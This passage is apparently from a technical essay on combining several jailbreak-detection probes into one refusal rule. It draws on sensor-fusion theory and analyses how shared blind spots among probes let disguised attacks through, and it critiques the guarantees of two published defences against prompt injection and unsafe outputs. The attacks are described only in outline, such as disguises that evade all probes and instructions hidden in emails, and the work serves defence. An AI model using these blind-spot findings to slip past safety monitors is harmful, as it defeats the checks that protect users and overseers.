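*Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (Zeng, Ren and Wu, 2021) describes the resulting ROC curve as a series of straight segments, one for each pattern, with the steepest first. The slope of a segment is the pattern's likelihood ratio, which is the increase in detection rate per unit increase in false-refusal rate. Raising the false-refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points catches another 0.54% of attacks just below a rate of 0.725%, but only another 0.007% just above it. An operator with a budget of 2% or 3% therefore gains little by using all of it on these probes at these thresholds.

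A 5% budget allows a comparison with a single probe, which falsely flags 5% of harmless requests. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) works out the random draw for three identical sensors whose combined false-alarm rate must equal that of one sensor. When exactly one probe flags a request, the system should refuse it with probability 1/3 − *f*/(3(1 − *f*)), where *f* is the false-alarm rate of one probe. At *f* = 5%, this probability is 31.6%, and the system catches 92.6% of attacks, compared with 80% for one probe.

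Two identical probes give no such gain. The best rule refuses whenever both flag and half the time when only one does, and it catches exactly 80%. For larger panels, Gül and Zoubir (2016) prove a similar result in *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing*: adding one more identical sensor to an odd number of them does not improve a majority vote that breaks ties with a fair coin. A fourth probe is therefore worth adding only if the designer also reconsiders how many flags to require for a refusal.

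Random draws are a problem in a jailbreak defence because an attacker whose request gets one flag can send it again. If the system refuses such requests 31.6% of the time, it will usually answer by the second attempt. A fixed rule avoids this. For example, the system could refuse if the first probe flags the request or if both of the others do. This rule refuses 5.24% of harmless requests and catches 92.8% of attacks, the same share that a random mixture would catch at that false-refusal rate.

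Without random draws, though, following the ranking may leave part of the budget unused when a pattern further down that adds fewer false refusals would still fit. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (Rahaman and Khan, 2017) shows that choosing the best fixed rule is then the 0-1 knapsack problem, in which a packer must take each item whole or leave it. For eleven sensors there are about 10⁶¹⁶ fixed rules, but a standard knapsack method finds the best one in about 61 million arithmetic operations. With three probes, a designer can list all 256 rules.

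### Probes of unequal quality

Counting flags makes sense only if a flag from any probe is equally strong evidence. Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for independent probes that differ in quality in 1986. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) summarises it as a weighted sum compared with a threshold.

The derivation takes logarithms so that the factors add instead of multiplying. Probe *i* contributes log(*c*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ) if it flags and log((1 − *c*ᵢ)/(1 − *f*ᵢ)) if it doesn't. The second amount is the same for every request without a flag from that probe, so one can subtract it in both cases and move it into the threshold. A probe without a flag then adds nothing, and a probe with a flag adds its weight:

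*w*ᵢ = log [ *c*ᵢ(1 − *f*ᵢ) / (*f*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)) ]

The system refuses if the weights of the probes that flagged add up to more than the threshold. A probe's weight is zero if it flags attacks and harmless requests at the same rate, and negative if it flags harmless requests more often. Zeng and colleagues note that reversing the output of a detector with negative weight can make it useful.

When the probes are independent and equally good, every weight is the same, so the sum depends only on the number of flags. The best rule is then to refuse when at least *k* probes flag, where the budget determines *k*. Any-flag refusal, majority voting and the unanimous rule are therefore each optimal for some budget.

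Suppose instead that one probe is much better than the others. Probe A catches 90% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of harmless requests, while B and C each catch 60% and falsely flag 10%. With natural logarithms, A's weight is 6.8 and the others' weights are 2.6 each, so a flag from A counts for more than flags from B and C together.

| Refuse when | False-refusal rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
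| at least two probes flag (majority) | 1.2% | 79.2% |
| A flags | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| A flags, or B and C both do | 2.0% | 93.6% |
| any probe flags | 19.8% | 98.4% |

Majority voting misses more jailbreaks and refuses more harmless prompts than probe A alone. Under majority voting, the system answers when only A flags, although that pattern has a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and refuses when only B and C flag, where the ratio is 3.6. Majority voting is therefore not the best rule for these probes under any false-refusal budget or any weighting of the two errors. Any-flag refusal is still optimal for a budget of 19.8%, because every pattern with a flag has a higher likelihood ratio than the pattern with none.

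In Rahaman and Khan's numerical example, a rule that only counts flags performed nearly as well as the best rule, even though the sensors differed. Their sensors were evidently less unequal than A, B and C, so it seems sensible to compute the weights, which takes a minute with three probes, before deciding whether they matter.

### From a budget to costs

A budget such as 1% is often a guess, and an operator may find it easier to say how many false refusals they would accept to stop one more attack. The lemma's ranking still applies, but the cutoff now depends on this trade-off instead of a fixed budget. If the operator would accept *m* false refusals to stop one attack, and there are *r* harmless requests for every harmful one, refusing a pattern is worthwhile when its likelihood ratio is above *r*/*m*.

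If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then *r* = 999. For the three equal probes, dividing 999 by each likelihood ratio gives the points at which the best rule changes:

| Cost of a miss, in false refusals | Cheapest rule | Share of its refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.24 | answer everything | – |
| 0.24 to 19 | unanimous | 80% |
| 19 to 1,400 | majority | 11% |
| 1,400 to 107,000 | any-flag | 0.7% |
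| above 107,000 | refuse everything | 0.1% |

The last column comes from multiplying each error rate by the number of requests it applies to. Under any-flag, one refusal in about 145 is correct, compared with one in nine under majority voting.

The boundary of about 1,400 between majority voting and any-flag refusal matches the earlier calculation. Accepting about 1,400 false refusals to stop one attack may be reasonable when the attack seeks instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but it is hard to defend when the attack seeks a rude joke. The lemma does not require the same *m* for every subject, so a system that can tell the subjects apart could refuse on any flag for weapons and use a majority vote for rude jokes.

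In this example, a request with exactly one flag is slightly less likely to be an attack than a request picked at random, since the likelihood ratio for this pattern is 0.71. The probes are good enough that the two missing flags outweigh the one that is present. Under the any-flag rule, about 95% of false refusals come from requests with exactly one flag.

With weaker probes, a missing flag is weaker evidence that a request is harmless. If each of three probes catches 40% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of harmless requests, as in the earlier Condorcet example, a lone flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Any-flag is the best rule if a miss is more than about 310 times as bad as a false refusal. A lone flag from either of two probes is more credible when the third probe misses nearly all attacks than when the third probe is good.

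Adding more probes has the opposite effect. With five probes that each catch 80% of attacks and falsely flag 5% of harmless prompts, the likelihood ratio when one probe flags and the other four don't is only 0.031. Any-flag refusal is then the best rule only if one miss is as bad as more than about 32,000 false refusals. The 2-of-5 rule is best from about 420 up to that point, and majority voting is best from about 5.5 to 420. A team that keeps refusing on any flag as it adds good general-purpose probes therefore moves further from the best rule with each addition, unless it also changes how it weighs misses against false refusals.

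All these boundaries fall when attacks are more common. If one request in ten is harmful, the point at which any-flag has the lowest expected loss for three probes drops to 13, as before, and 44% of its refusals are correct. The upper limit, above which shutting the service has the lowest expected loss, drops to about 960. The budget form of the problem doesn't need the base rate, so it is a good choice when nobody knows how many attacks to expect.

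Gül and Zoubir study another response to an unknown base rate, the minimax rule, which minimises the average error at the worst possible base rate. If the two kinds of error are weighted equally, the rule makes the miss rate equal to the false-refusal rate. With the three equal probes, this means refusing every request with two or more flags and 42% of those with one, which puts both rates at 6.4%. This is probably a poor choice for a public chatbot, where attacks are known to be rare and a 6.4% false-refusal rate would affect many people.

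### Where each probe should set its threshold

The lemma gives the best way to combine the flags once the score at which each probe flags has been set, but it doesn't determine those thresholds. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers working on networks of radar and sonar sensors studied how to choose the thresholds and the combining rule together, because their sensors could often send only a yes or a no to the centre that made the decision.

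Viswanathan and Varshney's main result for conditionally independent sensors is that each should apply a likelihood-ratio test to its own measurement. Their argument starts from the fact that the best combining rule is monotone, meaning that an extra flag never turns a refusal into an answer. If each probe's false-flag rate is fixed, the system's false-refusal rate is fixed too, and its detection rate can rise only if an individual probe catches more attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a probe catches the most attacks at a given false-flag rate when it flags the measurements with the highest likelihood ratios.

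For a probe with a numerical score, this amounts to an ordinary threshold if higher scores always mean higher likelihood ratios. The Gaussian scores in the earlier example have this property, but a real guard model's scores may not, especially at the extremes, where there are few examples to check.

Finding the thresholds themselves is harder. One method is to take each monotone rule in turn, find its best thresholds for the budget, and keep the winner. There are 20 monotone rules for three probes, 168 for four and 7,581 for five, so the method soon becomes impractical. For three it is manageable. Take the Gaussian probes whose scores each rise by 2 under attack, with 1% of harmless requests to spend. Giving probes with the same role the same threshold, the best results are:

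| Refuse when | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| at least two probes flag | 74% |
| all three flag | 70% |
| the first flags and so does either of the others | 68% |
| the first flags, or both of the others do | 64% |
| both of two probes flag, ignoring the third | 58% |
| any of the three flags | 56% |

The remaining rules do worse. The best threshold for a probe depends heavily on the rule used to combine the probes' flags. Under the unanimous rule, each probe should falsely flag 21.5% of harmless requests, which would make it useless by itself. Tsitsiklis makes the general point in *Decentralized Detection* that the best messages for sensors to send may be very poor decisions on their own. A team that tunes each probe to perform well alone before choosing a rule will often end up with the wrong thresholds.

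Tuning the thresholds one at a time fails for a different reason. If the system is already using its whole budget, lowering any one threshold alone would exceed it, so the procedure is stuck wherever it starts. Tsitsiklis describes instead adjusting each threshold in turn to reduce a weighted sum of missed jailbreaks and false refusals. This isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, but it had worked well in practice. The designer can then vary the weight on false refusals until their rate meets the budget, although some budgets may fall between two solutions and require a mixture of them.

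Identical thresholds are not always best for identical probes. In one of Tsitsiklis's counterexamples, a joint error by two sensors is disastrous, so they should use different thresholds to make joint errors rare. A less contrived counterexample uses only the ordinary probability of error. Still, the exceptions seem to matter little. *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection* (Irving and Tsitsiklis, 1992) proves that two sensors with independent Gaussian measurements can use the same rule without increasing the minimum expected loss. Tsitsiklis also shows that, as the number of identical sensors grows, errors shrink at the same rate with equal thresholds as with the best unequal ones, and numerical work found equal thresholds very good with as few as ten sensors. The total loss also changes little when the thresholds are moderately wrong, which helps when they have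 to be estimated.

Viswanathan and Varshney also report that any-flag and unanimous rules are suboptimal for large numbers of sensors. Such results usually concern similar sensors that all observe the same signal, so they aren't strong evidence against any-flag refusal with specialised probes that each detect a different disguise. In the earlier calculations, any-flag did far better than voting with such probes.

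Reducing each probe's score to yes or no loses information that even the best thresholds can't recover. Thomopoulos and colleagues compared ways of combining four sensors that each detected 95% of signals at a 5% false-alarm rate. Combining the sensors' yes-or-no decisions with a 2-of-4 rule detected 99.95% of signals with a 1.4% false-alarm rate. Combining their raw measurements detected 99.98% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

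### What the designer has to know

To rank the patterns, the designer needs to know how often each one occurs among attacks and among harmless requests. The Chair-Varshney rule needs only two rates per probe because it assumes the probes' decisions are independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) extends the rule to correlated decisions, which requires estimating many more quantities.

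Even the two rates may be unavailable. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes estimating them during operation by checking each detector against the combined decision of all the others. That could work for sensors that fail independently, but if all the jailbreak probes miss an attack, the procedure counts every one of them as correct. Estimating the rates from labelled attacks and harmless requests is safer.

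The other assumption is that attacks keep producing the same patterns. The detection rate depends on this, but the false-refusal budget doesn't, because it concerns only harmless requests. Suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests so that only one of the three equal probes still catches 80% of them, while the other two flag them no more often than harmless requests. Majority voting still refuses 0.7% of harmless requests, but its detection rate falls from 89.6% to 7.9%, while the detection rate of any-flag refusal falls from 99.2% to 82%.

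The ranking also has to change. If attackers use three such disguises equally often, each detected by a different probe, the likelihood ratio of a single flag rises from 0.71 to about 5.5, even though every probe still flags exactly the same harmless requests. With one harmful request in 1,000, any-flag refusal is then justified if a miss is more than about 180 times as bad as a false refusal, compared with 1,400 times before.

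## How shared blind spots change the calculation

A shared blind spot is a set of harmful requests that all the probes miss for the same reason, such as a disguise that appears in none of their training data. Most of the error rates worked out so far rest on the assumption that no such set exists. The Neyman-Pearson lemma still holds when the probes' errors are related, but multiplying their individual rates no longer gives the frequency of each pattern of flags.

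Suppose probes A and B are two wordings of one question and always give the same verdict, while C errs independently of them. Each probe catches 80% of attacks and falsely flags 5% of harmless requests. A and B flag without C on 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of attacks and 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of harmless requests, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.4. C flags alone at the same rates, so the ratio is the same. If all three probes erred independently, the ratio would be 54 when only A and B flag and 0.71 when only C flags.

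Because A and B always agree, C never changes the majority vote. Majority voting refuses a prompt that only A and B flag but answers one that only C flags, although the two patterns are equally strong evidence of an attack. It therefore misses 20% of attacks, as a single probe would. Any-flag refusal misses 4% of attacks and falsely refuses 9.75% of harmless prompts, the same as it would with A and C alone.

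### Limits that hold for any probes

Some limits on the error rates hold no matter how the probes depend on one another. An attack gets past an any-flag rule only if every probe misses it, so the rule never misses more attacks than its best probe does. Its false-refusal rate can't exceed the sum of the probes' false-flag rates.

Unlike any-flag refusal, majority voting can miss more attacks than any of its probes would miss alone. Suppose probes A and B both miss one tenth of attacks, A and C both miss a different tenth, and B and C both miss another. Each probe misses 20% of attacks, but a majority vote misses 30%. Any-flag refusal would miss none of them.

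For a *k*-of-*n* rule in general, each false refusal uses up at least *k* false flags, and each missed attack uses up at least *n* − *k* + 1 individual misses. Hence:

- false-refusal rate ≤ (sum of the probes' false-flag rates) / *k*
- miss rate ≤ (sum of the probes' miss rates) / (*n* − *k* + 1)

For three probes that each catch 80% of attacks and falsely flag 5% of harmless requests, the possible ranges are:

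| Rule | False-refusal rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag | 5% to 15% | 0% to 20% |
| Majority | 0% to 7.5% | 0% to 30% |
| Unanimous | 0% to 5% | 20% to 60% |

These ranges are wide, so a designer can predict rather little about the system from each probe's accuracy alone. Any-flag's false-refusal rate is the most predictable relative to its size, because the 14.3% expected if the probes are independent is already close to the upper limit. Dependence can hardly raise that rate but can lower it a lot. By contrast, dependence could raise any-flag's miss rate to 25 times the 0.8% expected under independence.

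### The identity for two probes

With two probes, a single number, the phi coefficient, is enough to describe how their errors depend on each other within a class of requests. It is the correlation between the probes' yes-or-no error records and ranges from −1 to 1. Let the probes' miss rates be *p*₁ and *p*₂.

1. Write 1 for each attack that a probe misses and 0 for each that it catches. The average of the first probe's record is *p*₁, and its standard deviation is √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)).
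2. Multiplying the two records gives 1 only when both probes miss the attack, so the average of the product is the joint miss rate.
3. The covariance is that average minus *p*₁*p*₂.
4. Phi is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations.

Rearranging gives the rate at which any-flag misses attacks:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the probes erred independently, and the second corrects for dependence between them. For SelfDefend's two copies of GPT-4 under the PAIR attack, the identity gives a phi of about 0.43. Phi could not have exceeded 0.50 in this case, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two individual miss rates. The weaker probe can therefore add almost nothing even when phi is well below 1.

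The correction matters more when each probe misses few attacks. With a phi of 0.1, two probes that each miss 20% of attacks jointly miss 5.6%, compared with 4% if they were independent. Two probes that each miss 1% jointly miss 0.109%, compared with 0.01%, about eleven times as many. Claims of very low miss rates for stacked defences therefore depend on correlations that would look negligible in a small test.

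The same identity applies to false flags, with false-flag rates in place of miss rates. A positive phi then reduces false refusals under any-flag refusal, since two false flags on the same request cause only one false refusal.

### Three probes with a shared blind spot

Suppose the three probes share a blind spot covering 10% of attacks, and each probe flags those attacks only 5% of the time, the same rate as for harmless requests. The probes' verdicts are independent for attacks within the blind spot, and also for attacks outside it. Each probe still catches 80% of attacks overall, so testing each probe alone would show no change.

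1. To keep the average at 80%, each probe must catch (0.80 − 0.10 × 0.05) / 0.90 = 88.3% of the other attacks.
2. Any-flag misses 0.95³ = 85.7% of attacks in the blind spot and 0.117³ = 0.16% of the rest. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives 8.7%.
3. Majority voting misses 99.3% of attacks in the blind spot and 3.8% of the rest, which gives 13.3%.

With independent probes, any-flag refusal would miss 0.8% of jailbreaks and majority voting 10.4%. The shared blind spot multiplies any-flag's misses by eleven and majority voting's by less than 1.3. Any-flag still misses fewer, but most of its advantage depended on the assumption that at least one probe would nearly always flag a jailbreak.

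Any two of these probes jointly miss 10.25% of attacks, so phi is (0.1025 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.39. The false-flag rates are unchanged, so the likelihood ratios change only because attacks now produce different patterns:

| Flags | Ratio with independent probes | Ratio with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 4,963 |
| 2 | 54 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

The ratio still rises with the number of flags, so majority voting remains the best rule when the limit on false refusals is 0.7%, and any-flag when it is 14.3%. The blind spot does change how bad a miss must be to justify each rule. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, any-flag was the best rule without the blind spot when a miss was between 1,400 and 107,000 times as bad as a false refusal. With the blind spot, that range shrinks to between about 2,900 and 9,800.

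Shared blind spots move both ends of the range in which any-flag refusal is the best policy, because one flag becomes weaker evidence of an attack and no flags become weaker evidence of safety. An operator who cares enough about misses to refuse on a single flag is therefore closer to the point where not offering the service would be better.

Adding probes with the same blind spot does little to improve the defence. With five probes, any-flag refusal still misses 7.7% of attacks while refusing 22.6% of harmless requests, and majority voting misses 11.2% of attacks. Attacks in the blind spot produce the same patterns of flags as harmless requests, so any rule for combining the flags refuses both at the same rate. A system that refuses 1% of harmless requests will therefore catch only 1% of the attacks in the blind spot and miss at least 9.9% of all attacks, regardless of how many probes it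 has or how it combines their flags. Reducing these misses without refusing more harmless requests requires a probe that can distinguish some of those attacks from harmless requests.

In *Optimum multisensor fusion of correlated local decisions*, Drakopoulos and Lee (1991) found a similar pattern for radar-style detectors. As the correlation between detectors rose, the whole system performed worse, and adding detectors helped less.

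### When the probes make the same false flags

Harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons or a nurse's question about lethal doses, can also trigger all the probes for the same reason. Suppose 5% of harmless requests are like this, and each probe flags them 80% of the time. To keep its overall false-flag rate at 5%, each probe must flag about 1.05% of the other harmless requests.

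Any-flag then refuses 7.9% of harmless requests instead of 14.3%, because many of the false flags land on the same requests. Majority voting gets worse, from 0.7% to 4.5%, because a second probe often repeats the first one's mistake. The table combines this model with the blind spot:

| Errors that coincide | Any-flag: false refusals, misses | Majority: false refusals, misses | Likelihood ratio of one flag |
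|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3%, 0.8% | 0.7%, 10.4% | 0.71 |
| Misses | 14.3%, 8.7% | 0.7%, 13.3% | 0.34 |
| False flags | 7.9%, 0.8% | 4.5%, 10.4% | 2.8 |
| Both | 7.9%, 8.7% | 4.5%, 13.3% | 1.3 |

Shared misses weaken the case for any-flag, while shared false flags strengthen it, so dependence between probes does not favour one rule in general. When both occur at these rates, switching from majority voting to any-flag catches another 4.6% of attacks and refuses another 3.4% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the switch is worthwhile once a miss is about 740 times as bad as a false refusal, roughly half the figure for independent probes.

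The false refusals from DoubtProbe's two checks overlap more than they would by chance. If the checks' errors were independent, refusing whenever either one flagged a prompt would have given a false-refusal rate of about 2.9%, but the measured rate was 1.9%.

Shared false flags also limit how strongly agreement between probes can indicate an attack. In this model, a request with three flags has a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 4,096 for independent probes. Adding more probes can't raise the ratio above 20, because one harmless request in 20 looks just like an attack. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 98% of the requests flagged by all three probes would be harmless.

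### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

When there are three or more probes, measuring phi for each pair isn't enough to work out the system's error rates, because the same pairwise correlations can go with very different chances that all the probes fail.

In the blind-spot model, each probe misses 20% of attacks and each pair jointly misses 10.25%. If all three miss a share *t* of attacks, each of the three pairs misses another 10.25% − *t* that the third probe catches. A majority vote misses any attack that at least two probes miss, so its miss rate is 3 × (10.25% − *t*) + *t* = 30.75% − 2*t*. Any-flag misses only *t*, which can be anything from 0.5% to 10.25% without changing any pairwise correlation.

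| How the misses overlap, with phi = 0.39 for every pair | Any-flag misses | Majority misses |
|---|---|---|
| As few triple misses as possible | 0.5% | 29.8% |
| No three-way correlation | 4.6% | 21.7% |
| Drakopoulos and Lee's one-index model | 6.7% | 17.4% |
| Shared blind spot | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| As many triple misses as possible | 10.3% | 10.3% |

Among shared misses, triple misses are the worst for any-flag refusal and the best for majority voting, because each attack that gets through uses up three individual misses instead of two. Triple misses can exceed the independent rate even when phi is zero for every pair of probes. Three probes that each miss 20% of attacks and show no pairwise correlation could all miss the same 4%, five times the 0.8% expected if their misses were fully independent.

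*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* deals with this by using correlations of every order. The method starts from the probability that a pattern would have with independent detectors and multiplies it by a correction. For three probes with the same miss rate *p*, the probability that all of them miss is

*p*³ × (1 + 3φ*z*² + τ*z*³), where *z* = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)

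Here τ is the three-way correlation, the average product of the three standardised error records. In the blind-spot model, *z* = 2 and τ = 0.65. Leaving out the τ term would give a miss rate of 4.6%, about half the true rate. When all the correlations are zero, the correction disappears and the rule reduces to the Chair-Varshney weighted vote.

Modelling three probes requires four correlations for each class of requests, one for each pair and one for the trio. Five probes require 26, and ten require 1,013. A small team would find it easier to count how often each complete pattern of flags occurs, at least for three or four probes. Rahaman and Khan's knapsack method can then use these measured frequencies in place of products of individual rates.

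Drakopoulos and Lee also analysed a simpler structure that needs only one index, ρ, for each class. Pratas, Marchetti and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing for Disaster Relief Networks in Correlated Environments*, reproduce the resulting formula for identical detectors. If *j* detectors have already made an error that each makes with probability *p*, the next one makes it too with probability

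(*p* + ρ(*j* − *p*)) / (1 + (*j* − 1)ρ)

With *p* = 20% and ρ = 0.39, the second probe misses 51% of the attacks that the first one missed, and the third misses 65% of those that got past both. The formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from one request to the next, but a blind spot is more abrupt. As a result, the formula predicts that all three probes miss 6.7% of attacks, when the true figure is 8.7%.

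### When counting flags is still the best rule

A *k*-of-*n* rule can remain optimal when the probes are dependent if two conditions hold. First, the probes must be exchangeable, meaning that within each class the probability of a pattern depends only on how many probes flagged, so patterns with the same count have the same likelihood ratio. Second, the likelihood ratio must rise with the count, so that ranking patterns by either one gives the same order. Pratas and colleagues credit Vergara (2007), in *On the equivalence between likelihood ratio tests and counting rules*, with showing that the second condition nearly always holds for detectors that catch signals far more often than they raise false alarms.

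More flags can sometimes be weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose 4% of harmless requests quote a famous jailbreak word for word, as a security article might, and all three probes flag them. The probes' other false flags are independent, and each probe still flags 5% of harmless requests in total. If attacks produce independent flags as before, three flags are only 13 times as likely from an attack as from a harmless request, while exactly two are about 1,240 times as likely. This is because attacks often evade one probe, but harmless requests hardly ever get exactly two flags. With a false-refusal budget below 4%, the best rule would refuse requests with two flags and answer those with three. Recognising the quotations would work better, but a designer could not discover the problem from flag counts alone.

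Even when counting detections is optimal, the best number to require depends on how correlated the detectors are. In simulations of five and ten radio detectors, Pratas and colleagues found that this number changed with the correlation. Their system finds the right number by trial and error. It transmits when it judges a channel to be free, and lowers the required count if the channel too often turns out to be in use. A jailbreak defence rarely gets such prompt feedback, because a user whose attack succeeds has no reason to report it.

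Finding the best thresholds also becomes harder. In *Fusing Dependent Decisions for Hypothesis Testing With Heterogeneous Sensors*, Iyengar, Niu and Varshney (2012) point out that a separate likelihood-ratio test at each detector may no longer be best when the measurements are dependent, and that the general design problem is NP-complete, so in practice no known method solves large cases efficiently. They also note that the classical rules require the designer to know either the correlation coefficients (for Drakopoulos and Lee's rule) or the complete joint distribution (for the rule with correlations of all orders) in advance.

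### When the weights have to change

Counting flags is not enough when the probes are not exchangeable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this problem for language-model judges that vote yes or no on an item. It uses an Ising model, which gives each judge its own tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together.

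If these pairwise tendencies are the same for both classes of items, they cancel out of the likelihood ratio, so the best rule is still a weighted vote. Its weights, however, differ from those for independent judges. If the tendencies differ between the classes, the rule also needs a term for each pair, which adds or subtracts evidence when both judges in the pair vote yes.

Their example shows how much the weights can change. Judges 1 and 3 nearly always agree, while judge 2 tends to differ from them. On one item, judge 1 votes no and the others vote yes. The true probability that the answer is yes is 3.8%, but a calculation that assumes independence gives 96.8%, even when it uses each judge's exact error rates. Taken alone, a yes from judge 2 is about 14 times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no, mostly because judge 2's votes reflect how the other two vote. Once those two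 votes are known, a yes from judge 2 lowers the odds of yes by a factor of about eight.

The numbers are artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a more useful test, in which six real models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether online comments were toxic. The aggregation methods had to estimate the judges' reliability without the correct labels.

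| Method | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 69% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 72% |
| Weighted vote, with the same dependence in both classes | 77% |
| Vote with pair terms, with different dependence in each class | 79% |

Correcting for dependence between the judges improved accuracy more than weighting them by accuracy did. But the gain could be quite different for a jailbreak defence, because the comments were drawn equally from four bands of toxicity, so many were borderline, and because accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

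Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that the loss from ignoring dependence can persist with any number of judges. In their model, nearly all judges give a positive item the same label, usually the right one but sometimes the wrong one. A rule that assumes independence treats the wrong consensus as overwhelming evidence that the item is negative, so its error rate never falls to zero. Votes on negative items are more mixed, so the best rule avoids this mistake by classifying an item as positive when nearly all judges label it negative.

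That solution probably wouldn't help against jailbreaks. It works only if harmless requests produce visibly mixed votes, but when the probes are good, nearly all of them leave a harmless request unflagged, and the votes on an attack in the blind spot look the same. Pairwise models may also describe a blind spot poorly. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a hidden common cause produces roughly pairwise dependence only when its effect is weak, and that a skewed cause adds three-way terms. A blind spot that hides 10% of attacks almost completely has a strong effect and is skewed.

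### Two published guarantees

Two recent defences come with proofs that errors fall exponentially as votes are added. Both proofs use independence, but they apply it to different things.

The first is AEGIS, which Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, built to detect indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. AEGIS places an activation probe at each of several layers of the model and sets its threshold so that it falsely flags at most a share β of harmless inputs. In one version, the layers vote, and the system raises an alarm if at least Γ of *L* layers flag. If the layers' false flags are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent variables strays from its average, gives

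false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2*L*(Γ/*L* − β)²)

The calculation assumes that errors on harmless inputs are independent between layers. A harmless email wrongly flagged at one layer must be no more likely than any other harmless email to be wrongly flagged at the next. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption for layers that are not adjacent, but their experiments use a window of three or seven layers starting from a chosen depth, which suggests that the layers are adjacent. Each layer also works on the output of the one before it, so an unusual phrase could easily affect them all.

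The table uses their example of β = 10% with a majority vote:

| Layers | Published bound | Exact rate if independent | Rate if the layers always agree | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.6% | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 7 | 4.5% | 0.3% | 10% | 17.5% |

With three layers, the bound is weaker than the 10% that each layer guarantees alone. With seven it is stronger, but it could fail if the layers are not independent. An appendix to the paper says the independence assumption gives a worst-case bound, but the limitations section correctly calls the bound optimistic. The bound also covers only false alarms, so it would hold even for a system that missed every attack.

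The experiments don't test the bound, because by default they average the layers' standardised scores instead of counting votes. In them, AEGIS missed at most about 0.2% of each of eight kinds of attack on Qwen3-4B. The text gives its false-alarm rate as 0.29%, but the results table lists 0.0290, or 2.9%, and only 2.9% fits the reported accuracy of about 98.5%.

The second guarantee comes from Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model drafts a response, and *n* copies of a checker vote on it. If fewer than *k* approve, the first model drafts new responses until one passes. The checkers use the same model and prompt, so their votes differ only through random sampling.

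Repeated checks of one response are independent here by design, because each checker samples its answer without seeing the others. This does not make errors independent across responses or requests. The checker may miss one harmful response 5% of the time and another 95% of the time, and more votes make it more certain that the checkers will catch the first and miss the second.

The phi coefficient measures this difference. Let *q* be the chance that a single check flags a particular attack, and let *c* be the average of *q* over all attacks. The phi between two repeated checks is the variance of *q* divided by *c*(1 − *c*). If every attack has *q* = 0.8, phi is zero, and three checks under an any-flag rule miss only 0.8% of attacks because repetition reduces random error. If the checker always flags the same 80% of attacks and never flags the rest, phi is 1, and any number of checks misses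 20% because repetition can't remove a blind spot. The checker's average accuracy is the same in both cases.

Watts and Sokol partly account for this. Their first estimator gives all bad responses the same approval rate, while their second gives each sampled response its own rate, which allows for some being especially convincing. In one task, a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user trying to extract it. Without checkers, it revealed the password in 11 of 50 attempts. Reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked answer by the first estimator and 160 times as much by the second.

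They then tested the system with six checkers, four of which had to approve a response. Of 1,000 approved responses, 3.2% were unsafe (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.5%). The first estimator had predicted 2.2%. The second, which allows for differences between responses, had predicted 4.2% and so erred on the side of caution. In a second task, which tested resistance to a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, both predictions fell within that task's 95% confidence interval. These results support the estimators at failure rates of a few per cent, but each task used one fixed prompt, and the second estimator was based on only 11 unsafe responses in the password task. The results provide only weak evidence about failure rates as low as one in a trillion and no evidence about new jailbreaks.

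The proof also assumes that the response the checker approves most often is safe. Suppose an attacker finds a request for which half the drafts are harmful and half are refusals, and the checker approves 90% of the harmful drafts but only 80% of the refusals. Without checkers, 50% of the outputs are harmful. Requiring four approvals out of six raises this to 52%, and requiring 51 out of 60 raises it to 81%.

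For most jailbreaks, a safety checker probably approves a plain refusal more often than any other response, so the condition seems plausible. But as the number of checkers grows in the way the proof describes, the system almost always returns the response with the highest approval rate. If the checker judges only safety, that response may be a refusal even when the request is harmless. The proof bounds the rate of unsafe outputs but not the rate of false refusals.

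## Testing whether one model's self-assessments fail together

A team has to run all its probes on the same requests and see which mistakes coincide, because testing each probe alone can't reveal a shared blind spot. This matters most for self-assessments by one model. They are easy to add, since each needs only a new prompt, but they all depend on the same training.

### Counting joint errors

The test has four steps:

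1. Collect attacks and harmless requests, have people check the labels, and note which kind of jailbreak each attack uses.
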